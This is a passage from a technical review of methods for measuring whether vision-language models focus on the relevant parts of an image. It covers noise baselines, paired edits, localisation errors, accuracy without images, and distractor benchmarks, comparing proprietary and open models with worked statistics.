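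Proprietary models can vary far more when the answer is a number. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three models what percentage of each of 153 photographs was burned skin. They submitted each photograph five times to each model through its maker's website, which offers no temperature control. The median gap between the highest and lowest of the five answers was 25 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Claude Fable 5. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) used an easier kind of question, which of two images had better contrast or colour. Variability was only 1 to 2 per cent for Claude over three repetitions, and typically less than 10 per cent for the other models. Because a model's random variation depends on the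 task, the baseline has to come from the same images and questions as the test.

### How noise lowers a focus score

Run-to-run variation pulls a focus score towards 1, and even modest noise has a large effect. In Model A's 10 × 10 map, the 10 relevant cells score 0.90 each and account for 0.91 of the total, while the other 90 cells score 0.01 each. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every difference between the original and a masked copy raises the average absolute score of those 90 cells from 0.01 to about 0.08, and their sum from 0.9 to about 7.2. The relevant cells still add up to about 9.0, so their share falls to 9.0 out of 16.2, or 0.56. The focus score therefore falls from 9.1 to 5.6, although the model uses the same parts of the image.

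Noise of this size is realistic for a proprietary service that returns only text, because the researcher has to estimate each probability by counting answers. If the true probability of "38" is 0.8, the difference between the estimated log-probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.1, even with fifty answers to the original and fifty to a masked copy. An open model that returns its log-probabilities would have much less noise, so a comparison based on such maps would be biased against proprietary models. Comparing an open model's log-probability shifts with a proprietary model's flip rates has the opposite bias.

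A single error in the unedited measurement is harder to notice, because the researcher subtracts every masked result from the same original. If the log-probability for the original chart is 0.1 too high, all 100 scores rise by 0.1. The relevant share falls to about 0.50, and the map shows an even response to the whole image. The unedited image therefore needs more repetitions than any single masked copy.

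A claim that a model "responds stochastically to the whole image" therefore requires a baseline of repeated identical queries.

### Correcting a map

The first step is to submit the unedited image and each masked copy several times, average the signed differences, and only then take absolute values. In the example, ten repetitions reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.03 and bring the relevant share back up to 0.79. A hundred repetitions bring the share to 0.90. Averaging the absolute values instead would leave the outside cells at 0.08 however many times the researcher repeated the test.

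Next, the researcher can make the whole map again, including new measurements of the original, and see whether the same faint cells stand out. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) did something similar for text, recomputing the importance of each word in a prompt ten times under identical conditions. The scores for GPT-3.5 were nearly the same each time, while those for Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1 varied more.

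For focus, the comparison between the two maps should leave out the relevant region. Two noisy maps of Model A would have a correlation of about 0.88 over the whole grid, because the same ten cells are strong in both. Over the other 90 cells, the correlation would be close to zero, which shows that the apparent pattern there was noise. If those cells had real differences with a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to the noise, the expected correlation would be 0.5. This check would not detect a perfectly even response, which has no pattern to repeat, but the average signed score would be above zero in both maps.

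Signed averages can also miss the effect of an edit. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), which tested automated data analysis, points out that positive and negative changes can cancel when an edit makes results more volatile without moving them in a consistent direction. The spread of answers for the original and edited images is therefore worth reporting along with the average difference.

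### Correcting a flip rate

Suppose a researcher submits 500 original charts twice and the two answers disagree in 6 per cent of cases. On another 500 charts, the answer differs between the original and a copy with a new logo in 8 per cent of cases. The excess is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the test shows no effect of the logo, although it can't rule out a small one. Without the repeated originals, the researcher might have reported that the logo changed 8 per cent of the answers. Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true excess of 2 points would take about 2,550 charts in each group.

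Using the same charts for both comparisons helps. If 20 of 500 charts change in both comparisons, 10 only on resubmission and 20 only with the new logo, the excess is again 2 points but the standard error falls to 1.1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains what repetition can add. With A for a model's score, x for the question and ε for the randomness in its answer,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

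Some of the variance comes from differences between questions, and only more questions will average it out. The rest comes from different answers to the same question, and repeated submissions reduce it. In paired comparisons of models, Wang found that the variance between answers to the same question was typically larger, so repetition was worthwhile. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends pairing and repeated answers, but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

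Flip rates have a further flaw that more data won't fix. Suppose the model answers "38" with probability p on the original chart and q on the edited one, and otherwise answers "41". Two submissions of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and an original and an edited copy disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.8 and the new logo raises q to 0.9, the rates are 32 and 26 per cent. The edit seems to have less than no effect, although it changed the probability of the answer by ten points. Repeating the edited chart as well solves this, because

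$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{original vs edited}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\underbrace{2p(1-p)}_{\text{original twice}} + \underbrace{2q(1-q)}_{\text{edited twice}}\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

The excess here is 0.01. It is never negative, but it is very small when the shift is modest, so with repeated answers it is better to compare the share of "38" directly.

For an individual image, a permutation test estimates how often random variation alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose the model answers "38" in eight of ten submissions of the original and four of ten with the new logo. The researcher pools the 20 answers, repeatedly deals them at random into two groups of ten, and records how often the number of "38" answers in the two groups differs by at least four. This happens about 17 per cent of the time, so a fall from eight to four is weak evidence that the logo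 affected the answers.

### Noise or a response to any edit

If an edit changes a model's output more than repeating the same query does, the model is responding to the edit, but not necessarily to the content the researcher meant to change. Replacing a logo, for example, also changes the file's compression and the colours in that corner. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared edits to medical text, such as changing a patient's gender, with repeated sampling of the unedited prompt. The edit had a larger effect than resampling in 14 of 24 tests, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of a harmless paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 tests to 2. Even so, a study of images would need a harmless edit of similar size as a second control.

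Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine models that grade other models' reasoning about images. They measured how often a verdict changed when an edit reversed the correct verdict, then subtracted how often it changed when they only re-encoded the image. Their averages imply that re-encoding changed roughly 1 to 4 per cent of verdicts for the open models and 3 to 9 per cent for the proprietary ones. This whole difference could be run-to-run variation rather than greater sensitivity to irrelevant pixels in the proprietary models. The open models always took the most probable token, while the proprietary ones ran without a fixed temperature or seed, and Khanbayov and Kurban did not run any condition twice to measure this variation.

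Random variation can also be small. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 text tasks ten times each at temperature zero, and the result varied between runs on only 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of tasks. They report that harmless rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning, but this ratio appears to compare the spread of individual results with the spread of whole-run averages, which averaging makes much smaller. Converted to the share of individual results that change, their figures suggest that rewording changes about 3 per cent and rerunning about 1 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that each changes about 1 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B.

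### When an irrelevant edit makes answers less stable

A model's answers can vary at random and still depend on the image, because an edit to the image can change how much they vary. In *AI-Based Spatial Burn Assessment with MLLMs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked the same three proprietary models which part of the body was burned. They submitted each photograph five times by itself and five times beside a two-tone mask, which marked the burned area but showed no anatomy and so was no help with this question.

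| Model | Same answer all five times, photograph alone | Same answer all five times, with mask | Accuracy, photograph alone | Accuracy, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 45.1% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

When the mask is present, Gemini's rate of disagreement is far above its baseline of less than 1 per cent, so Gemini is responding to the added panel even though its individual answers look random. A researcher who measured the noise only with the mask present might have dismissed this response as run-to-run variation. The cause may be the two-panel layout rather than the content of the mask, since the study did not test a blank second panel. The result also counts against treating proprietary models as uniformly focused, because two were almost unaffected and the third lost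 half its accuracy.

### Majority vote and strict consistency

Repeated answers can improve on one measure and worsen on another. Majority voting counts a question as correct if the most common answer is right, while strict consistency requires the same answer every time. In a 2026 test on circuit diagrams and Karnaugh maps (grids for simplifying logical expressions), perturbing the input raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority-vote accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent but lowered its strict consistency from 90 to 70 per cent.

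Ten questions with five submissions each could produce these percentages, as in this invented example:

| | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with 5 correct answers out of 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Questions with 4 correct out of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Questions with 2 correct out of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Strict consistency | 90% | 70% |
| Correct individual answers | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

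Under the perturbation, the share of correct answers to one question rose above half and the remaining errors spread over three questions, but the total number of correct answers stayed the same. A rise in majority-vote accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a perturbation helped. With so few questions, both changes could also be due to chance.

The two measures can differ widely on real images. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* reports results from repeated submissions of dental X-rays to ChatGPT and Gemini, which looked for pulp stones (small calcifications inside teeth). On average, 90.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers agreed with the majority for that image, but it gave the same answer every time for only 62.5 per cent of images. For Gemini the figures were 77.9 and 37.5 per cent. Strict consistency also falls as the number of repetitions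 grows, because each new submission is another chance to disagree, so it is not directly comparable between studies that used different numbers of repetitions.

Neither measure can detect an error that recurs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on pictures of familiar things with a detail altered, such as a logo with an extra stripe. On average, 93 per cent of the answers agreed with the most common one, but only 18 per cent were correct. Averaging does not remove recurring errors either. In the study of burn size, taking the mean of five answers reduced the average error from 18.8 to 17.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 12.3 to 10.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 7.9 to 7.7 for Claude Fable 5. Most of the error was systematic, as all three models tended to overestimate small burns and underestimate large ones.

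## Experiments that change the relevant region or the rest

Mapping the whole sales chart by occlusion takes more than two thousand calls to the model. A researcher who already knows which part of the chart matters can test focus with three images: the original, a copy with a change to the 2021 bar, and a copy with a similar change somewhere else. This paired design needs so few calls that researchers can run it on many models and thousands of questions, even with repeated submissions. However, it is difficult to find the relevant region automatically and to make the two changes comparable.

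### The paired design

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) describes an early form of the design. The model answers the question once with only the relevant objects and once with only the irrelevant ones. A well-grounded model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The method requires both results because a model that only keeps its answer in the first case may be ignoring the image altogether.

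With current models, researchers usually edit the pixels. Suppose a model changes its answer on 170 of 200 charts after an edit to the relevant bar, and on 16 of 200 after a similar edit elsewhere. The flip rates are 85 and 8 per cent, a difference of 77 percentage points. Some of the 8 per cent may be run-to-run variation, so researchers also need to run the model repeatedly on the unedited charts.

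Two edits of the same size can change an image by very different amounts. Blurring a 60 × 400 pixel area over the 2021 bar smears its edges, while blurring the same area of blank background changes no pixels. With the blank area as the control, any model that responds to the bar will look perfectly focused. A control that overlaps the relevant region makes a model look less focused than it is. *FiVL* (Aflalo, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues, 2024) placed control masks at random positions. The masks covered 16 to 24 per cent of the image on average, so many controls probably hid part of the relevant region. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a training method that edits a model's internal features instead of pixels, samples several control regions that match the relevant one in area and lie apart from it. Using several controls makes the result less dependent on one unusually busy or empty spot.

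### Finding the relevant region

A person can outline the relevant region in a few dozen images. For thousands, researchers tend to use a chain of programs like Zhang's, which takes a noun, uses a detector to draw a box around the matching object, and turns the box into a mask. Every step could fail on the sales question.

| Step | Possible failure on "What were sales in 2021?" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
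| Extract the noun | "Sales" is a quantity, and no object in the chart matches it | No region, or the whole chart |
| Draw a box | The box surrounds the 2022 bar | The "relevant" edit doesn't affect the correct answer |
| Refine to a mask | The mask covers the bar but not the axis | Necessary evidence counts as irrelevant |
| Edit the region | A light blur leaves the bar's height readable | The model rightly keeps its answer |

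Most of these errors weaken the response to the "relevant" edit or strengthen the response to the "irrelevant" one, so poor localisation tends to make models look less focused than they are. It distorts comparisons between models less, provided they all receive the same edited images.

Masks meant to cover the relevant region are often wrong. Aflalo and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out, from the text of each question and answer, the expressions that depended on the image. A detector and a segmentation model then located each expression in the image. Twelve people checked 557 samples and accepted 75 per cent of the expressions but only 58 per cent of the masks. In an automated check of 1,957 samples, GPT-4o recognised the expression in the masked area 46 per cent of the time. It classified the rest of the image as free of the expression in 72 per cent of cases, so some of the evidence may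 have stayed visible in the other 28 per cent. The masks worked best for concrete objects such as tennis players and bears, and worst for ideas such as "water pressure".

Researchers also have to decide what to do when the detector finds nothing. Aflalo and colleagues dropped those questions, which left 95 per cent of one benchmark but only 40 per cent of another. The remaining questions are probably those about concrete objects. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead treats the full image as the region. This keeps every case but leaves no irrelevant area for comparison.

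*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) reverses the order. It edits candidate regions first, then labels them by the effect on the answer. A segmentation model proposes objects, about seven per image on one benchmark. For each object, a judge model receives the image with that region masked, along with the question and the correct answer. The judge lists what should and shouldn't appear in the region to make the correct answer false, and an image generator fills it accordingly. The paper uses this inpainting rather than blur, which can leave an object recognisable, or a flat colour, which adds something new to the image.

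Inpainting could identify the axis of the sales chart as relevant even though the question never mentions it, provided that the segmentation model proposed the axis as a region. But the labels depend on the model that judges the edited images. If that model answers from the text alone, it will miss relevant regions, and if it has diffuse sensitivity, it will mark irrelevant ones as relevant. Other models would then score well for resembling the judge. Generated content can also make an irrelevant region relevant. If the question is "How many cats are there?", painting a cat on an empty wall changes the correct answer.

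### Three Visual Reliance Scores

At least three studies use the name Visual Reliance Score, each for a different quantity. For Aflalo and colleagues, it is the proportion of a model's accuracy that disappears when a mask covers the relevant region:

$$\mathrm{VRS} = \frac{\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{masked}}}{\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}.$$

GPT-4o, the only proprietary model of the seven tested, averaged 0.62 over three benchmarks. The open Pixtral-12B averaged 0.58, four other open models between 0.45 and 0.51, and the older BLIP-2 0.26. Pixtral was marginally ahead of GPT-4o on one benchmark (0.75 to 0.74), and Microsoft's small open model Phi-3 Vision was ahead of it on another (0.54 to 0.49).

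The random control masks provide better evidence about focus, although the results cover only two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Masking the relevant region removed 33 to 72 per cent of their accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Random masks of the same size removed at most 7 per cent, and in one case accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that open models of that period did not depend heavily on the whole image. It does not rule out diffuse sensitivity, because accuracy stays the same when equal numbers of answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

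*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) uses a score that is closer to a measure of focus. It reflects how clearly a model distinguishes changes to task-relevant content from changes to irrelevant content. Among eight models, GPT-4o had the highest score, 6.31, and the smallest response to irrelevant changes, −2.6 per cent. LLaVA-1.6 scored 4.73, and CLIP-ViL, a 2021 design, scored lowest at 1.66.

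These results only weakly support the view that proprietary models are more focused. GPT-4o is only one proprietary model, and the models it beat are old. Scores for open models of about 7 billion parameters ranged from 2.14 to 4.73, a spread of 2.59 points, while GPT-4o led LLaVA-1.6 by only 1.58. Because these open models are similar in size, their differences must come largely from training and design, either of which could also explain GPT-4o's lead.

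The March study also measured how well a model's intermediate steps were grounded in the image. This measure fell by 18.2 per cent after visual changes and by 3.1 per cent when the question was reworded, so the models were not merely reacting to any edit. For all eight models, relevant changes affected grounding more than the accuracy of the final answer. With GPT-4o, for example, a change in visibility lowered the grounding measure by 28.4 per cent. Comparing only final answers may therefore show smaller differences between models than comparing their intermediate steps.

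The third score, in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with a shuffled one. It involves no irrelevant region, so it measures how much a model gains from the image but not which part of the image helps. The 0.62 and 6.31 reported for GPT-4o can't be compared because they are on different scales.

### When relevant changes have little effect

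A model can also fail by responding too little to the relevant region, as the six open models in Zhang's blurring test often did. For example, suppose "38" and "41" are the only possible answers to the sales question. If blurring the bar lowers the probability of "38" from 0.95 to 0.85, the Visual Sensitivity Index is about 0.05, which is Zhang's threshold. If blurring lowers the probability to 0.10 instead, the index is about 2. A sample below the threshold may therefore show a real response that is too small to matter in most applications.

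The index uses only next-token probabilities, which suits models that answer directly. A model that writes out its reasoning might begin with "The" regardless of the bar's height, and would then seem insensitive even if its final answer changed.

Zhou and colleagues compared complete answers in their progressive blur test. On average, 32 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29 per cent from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48 per cent from LLaVA-1.6-7B stayed the same through all seven levels of blur, although the strongest level made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. At the strongest level alone, 49 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers matched the original, but many of these had changed at a lower level and then changed back.

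They also used pairs of images, one normal and one edited to change the correct count, such as the number of an animal's legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly on 138 of 197 normal images. On 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit, although it was now wrong.

In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), swapping a relevant entity in the image lowered the target answer's median rank among the model's possible outputs from 85th to 458th over 117 samples. Its average probability fell from 0.069 to 0.014 per cent. This is a large relative drop, but the model would not normally give an answer ranked 85th, so a flip rate could miss the effect completely.

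### Accuracy with no image at all

The simplest way to test how much a model depends on an image is to leave the image out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, did this with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, asking the questions as if the image were present. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with images.

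Results varied widely around that average. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper also gives the number of correct answers without images, which implies that the models kept between 47 and 75 per cent of their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro kept the smallest share on all three benchmarks.

Guessing inflates the ratio as well. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8 per cent correctly without images and 61.5 per cent with them, a ratio of 0.71. But the questions have up to five options, so random guessing would get about 20 per cent right. Subtracting 20 points from both figures lowers the ratio to 0.57. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction lowers it from 0.47 to 0.25. Both models still got a good deal of their accuracy from the text, but less than the uncorrected ratios suggest.

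GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories of question when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. Researchers often use such a prompt to find questions that a model can answer without the image, and it may miss many of them. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. When given the images, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4 per cent of the remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, which is below the rate for random guessing. The filter keeps only questions that the models got wrong from the text alone, and GPT-5.1 probably repeated some of those wrong answers after it received the image. The filtered score is therefore useful for comparing the three models, but it understates their general ability.

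Newer models still answer questions about a video when the video is missing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, asked ten models questions about short videos, including 631 that could not be answered from the videos. With the video present, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 47.9 per cent of these questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.4 per cent. With the video removed, the rates fell to 5.2 and 15.8 per cent. The eight open models ranged from 0.2 to 42.6 per cent without the video, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest rate. Proprietary models were not clearly better than open ones at declining to answer when the video was missing.

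### Why ignoring the image can look like focus

A model that answers the sales question from the text alone will give the same answer however the logo is edited, so its flip rate for irrelevant edits is zero, better than that of any model that uses the chart. The invented models below show why a study must also report the response to relevant edits.

| Model | Flip rate, relevant edit | Flip rate, irrelevant edit | Difference | Ratio |
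|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 90% | 2% | 88 points | 45 |
| Diffuse | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 3 |
| Answers half the questions from text | 45% | 1% | 44 points | 45 |
| Ignores the image | 0% | 0% | 0 points | undefined |

The ratio can't distinguish the focused model from one that uses the image only half the time. It is also unstable when irrelevant edits rarely change the answer. In a test with 100 images, one extra flip would raise the irrelevant rate from 1 to 2 per cent and halve the ratio. The difference avoids both problems, but a difference of 60 points could come from a diffuse model or from one that responds to 60 per cent of relevant edits and no irrelevant ones, so it is best to report both flip rates.

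The same confusion affects claims about robustness. In Zhou and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.6-7B lost the least accuracy at the strongest blur, 12.4 points compared with 22.8 and 28.4 for the two Qwen models. But it also kept the most answers unchanged through every level of blur, so at least part of its apparent robustness was probably insensitivity to the image.

Paired experiments can reduce the problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. These answers are more likely to depend on the image, although some will still be lucky guesses. The filter keeps different questions for each model, so comparisons between models should use only the questions that pass it for all of them.

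### When the surroundings are useful evidence

So far, the paired design has treated everything outside the relevant object as irrelevant. This is often wrong in photographs. If a mug on a kitchen counter is too blurred to recognise, the kettle next to it is useful evidence of what it is.

*Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation* (2024) tested this by adding noise to the object that a model had to name. The models could sometimes identify the type of object even when noise hid it completely, because the rest of the scene narrowed the possibilities. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) extended the test to newer vision-language models. It marked a region in each image, asked for the name of the object there, and varied both the noise and how well the object fitted the scene. Context again helped when noise obscured the target, and the models were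 also sensitive to whether the object belonged in the scene.

Adding noise to the target and to the context separately distinguishes two cases that a single measure of sensitivity to the background would treat alike. If a mug is clearly visible and noise on the kitchen around it changes the answer, the model is relying on the kitchen more than it needs to. If the mug is hidden, a response to the kitchen may be sensible.

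Context can also mislead. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased objects from photographs and left the things that usually accompany them. They might, for example, remove a computer mouse but leave the keyboard and screen, then ask whether there was a mouse. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. The model's reliance on context is

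$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{context suggests the object}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unrelated object}).$$

If a model wrongly reports a mouse 30 per cent of the time and a giraffe 4 per cent of the time, its reliance is 26 percentage points. Both questions use the same edited image, so traces of the editing affect both, which makes this a tighter control than a second edit elsewhere in the image. In a separate check on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

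A model's reliance on context was a poor predictor of its reliance on misleading text pasted onto the image. The rank correlation between the two was −0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. A model that resists one kind of irrelevant content may still be vulnerable to the other, so a single test of focus is unlikely to be enough. The study tested 40 models, all of them open, so it provides no comparison with proprietary ones.

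### VisualFLIP: edits that change the correct answer

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 proprietary and 12 open models in May 2026 on 687 pairs of images. The two images in a pair share a question, but a small edit gives them different correct answers. The edit might change the number of dots on a die, a printed weight, the position of an object or the angle of a mirror.

For 515 of the pairs, a program drew both images and calculated both answers, so the relevant content was known exactly without a detector. The other 172 came from an existing set of visual mathematics problems. For these, an AI model listed the relevant objects, people corrected the list, and an image generator made the edit. People checked every pair. Most of the images are diagrams, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

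Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model answers both images correctly. The collapse rate measures how often an answer persists when it should change. It covers only pairs with at least one correct answer:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same answer to both images and at least one correct}}{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer}}.$$

If a model answers 38 to both versions of the sales chart when the correct answers are 38 and 25, the pair counts as a collapse. Answers of 38 and 30 do not count, because the model responded to the change, although it misread the new bar.

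More accurate models tend to have lower collapse rates simply because a collapsed pair always has exactly one correct answer, and accurate models have few such pairs. To remove this effect, the last column of the table shows how often the model repeated its answer among pairs with exactly one correct answer. These figures are calculated from the published pair accuracy, collapse rate and single-image accuracy.

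| Model | Access | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Pairs with exactly one correct | Share of those with a repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | proprietary | 81.2% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | proprietary | 80.2% | 6.8% | 14.2% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 78.6% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | proprietary | 57.2% | 13.1% | 28.6% | 39% |
| Grok 4.3 | proprietary | 52.5% | 18.4% | 29.8% | 51% |
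| GPT-4o | proprietary | 23.3% | 50.6% | 47.2% | 76% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | open | 51.0% | 9.6% | 28.0% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 41.6% | 2.9% | 26.4% | 7% |
| GLM-4.6V | open | 38.7% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 26.5% | 47.7% | 45.8% | 75% |

The best proprietary models were far more accurate than the best open ones. Nine of the ten proprietary models from 2026 had higher pair accuracy than MiMo-v2.5, the leading open model. Age explains part of the overall gap between the groups, since most of the open models were from 2025. GPT-4o, from 2024, did about as well as Qwen3-VL-235B on both measures.

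The models rank differently on persistence. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models, and MiMo-v2.5 had a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. When these two open models got exactly one answer in a pair right, they usually gave two different answers, and they repeated an answer less often than any of the proprietary models in the table.

Kimi's figure may be too low because Zhu and colleagues limited each response to 4,096 tokens, and a response cut off before giving an answer could not count as a repeat. They warn that this lowers the collapse rate of models that often reach the limit. Some repeats also happen by chance. With five options, a model choosing at random among the four wrong ones would pick its earlier answer a quarter of the time, close to MiMo's 27 per cent.

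In a separate test, the collapse rate fell as the researchers changed more of the relevant elements. So models were most likely to repeat an answer when the decisive change was small, which is also when a person checking the output would be most likely to miss the error.

The results above come from separate calls for each image. When ten of the models received the second image in the same conversation as the first, some repeated their first answer much more often. Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 39.2 per cent of the eligible pairs, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8 per cent in separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose only slightly, from 10.1 to 11.4 per cent. The two rates have slightly different denominators, but Qwen's increase is large enough to be a good reason to start a new conversation for every image.

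Zhu and colleagues completed the paired design for five models by also editing irrelevant regions of matching size.

| Model | Access | Answers changed, relevant edit | Answers changed, irrelevant edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | proprietary | 96% | 2% | 94 points |
| GLM-4.6V | open | 77% | 18% | 59 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 76% | 20% | 56 points |
| Grok 4.3 | proprietary | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
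| GPT-5-mini | proprietary | 81% | 40% | 41 points |

The most focused model and the two least focused were all proprietary. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer almost exactly when it should have. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40 per cent of irrelevant edits, twice the rate of Qwen3-VL-235B.

The reasoning settings may have contributed to this result. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 ran with full reasoning, while the other models used low effort by default. Longer reasoning can add run-to-run variation, and the control can't separate that variation from the effect of the edits because it only compares edited images with originals. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini's result as answer instability. Running GPT-5-mini several times on the unedited images would show how much of the 40 per cent came from editing the irrelevant pixels.

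## Benchmarks that add irrelevant content, and the comparison of proprietary with open models

Researchers can also test focus by leaving the original content unchanged and adding something irrelevant. For example, they could paste a photograph of a beach beside the sales chart, or submit the photograph as a second image, and ask again about sales in 2021. The correct answer is still 38 million, and the researchers know exactly which pixels are new without using a detector. Several benchmarks of this kind cover both proprietary and open models, so they provide much of the evidence on whether the two groups differ in focus.

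### Choosing a distractor

Someone building a benchmark can easily add a relevant image by mistake. If the original image is one company's sales chart and the added image is another's, the question has two possible answers, and a model that gives the second one may not be distracted. To avoid this, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, screened candidate images and discarded any that could support an answer by themselves.

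*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a distractor is associated with the scene from whether it is true. In one item, the image shows birds above the Taj Mahal and the question is about the flying creatures. Kites, drones and bats are associated distractors because they also fly, while fish, cats and dogs are random ones. A statement can also be true of the scene, false of the scene but possible elsewhere, or false everywhere. In the sales example, "The logo is blue" may be true and irrelevant, but "Sales in 2021 were 52 million" contradicts the chart. A model that accepts the second statement may be relying on the user's statement more than on the image, which is a different fault from failing to ignore a logo. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 test items but deliberately reported no model results.

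### Lost accuracy and changed answers

Most benchmarks report how much accuracy a model loses when the distractor is present. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) splits this loss into two parts:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Flip}^{+} - \mathrm{Flip}^{-}.$$

Flip⁺ is the share of questions on which the model goes from right to wrong, and Flip⁻ is the share on which it goes from wrong to right. On a general benchmark, severe image corruptions caused Qwen3-VL-8B to go from right to wrong on 6.3 per cent of questions and from wrong to right on between 1 and 2 per cent. Accuracy therefore fell by about 5 points, although 7 to 8 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. Neither share includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

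Sometimes the gains and losses in accuracy almost cancel. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) wrote short instructions in red near the centre of images. The instruction to answer "Yes" raised accuracy from 73 to 81 per cent on questions whose correct answer was yes, and lowered it from 81 to 71 per cent on questions whose correct answer was no. With equal numbers of both types of question, average accuracy would fall only from 77 to 76 per cent, even though at least 9 per cent of the answers would have changed.

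Irrelevant text in the prompt can have a similar one-sided effect. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated sentences to questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy generally fell and answers shifted towards "no", especially when the prompt presented the sentences as possibly related to the image. On a benchmark where most correct answers are "no", this shift could look like an improvement.

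### Extra images and open models

The most recent of these distractor tests, published by Huynh and colleagues in November 2026, covers only open models. They adapted 9,052 questions from five benchmarks, pairing each with one relevant image and up to five distractors, and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. One distractor lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points, and five lowered it by 13.3.

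They also used a stricter measure, circular accuracy. The model answers each multiple-choice question several times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and the question counts as correct only if every answer is right. This magnifies small losses in accuracy: a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right in each of four orders would have a circular accuracy of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. On questions about the sizes of simple shapes, Qwen2.5-VL's circular accuracy fell from 70.7 per cent with no distractors to 36.4 per cent with five.

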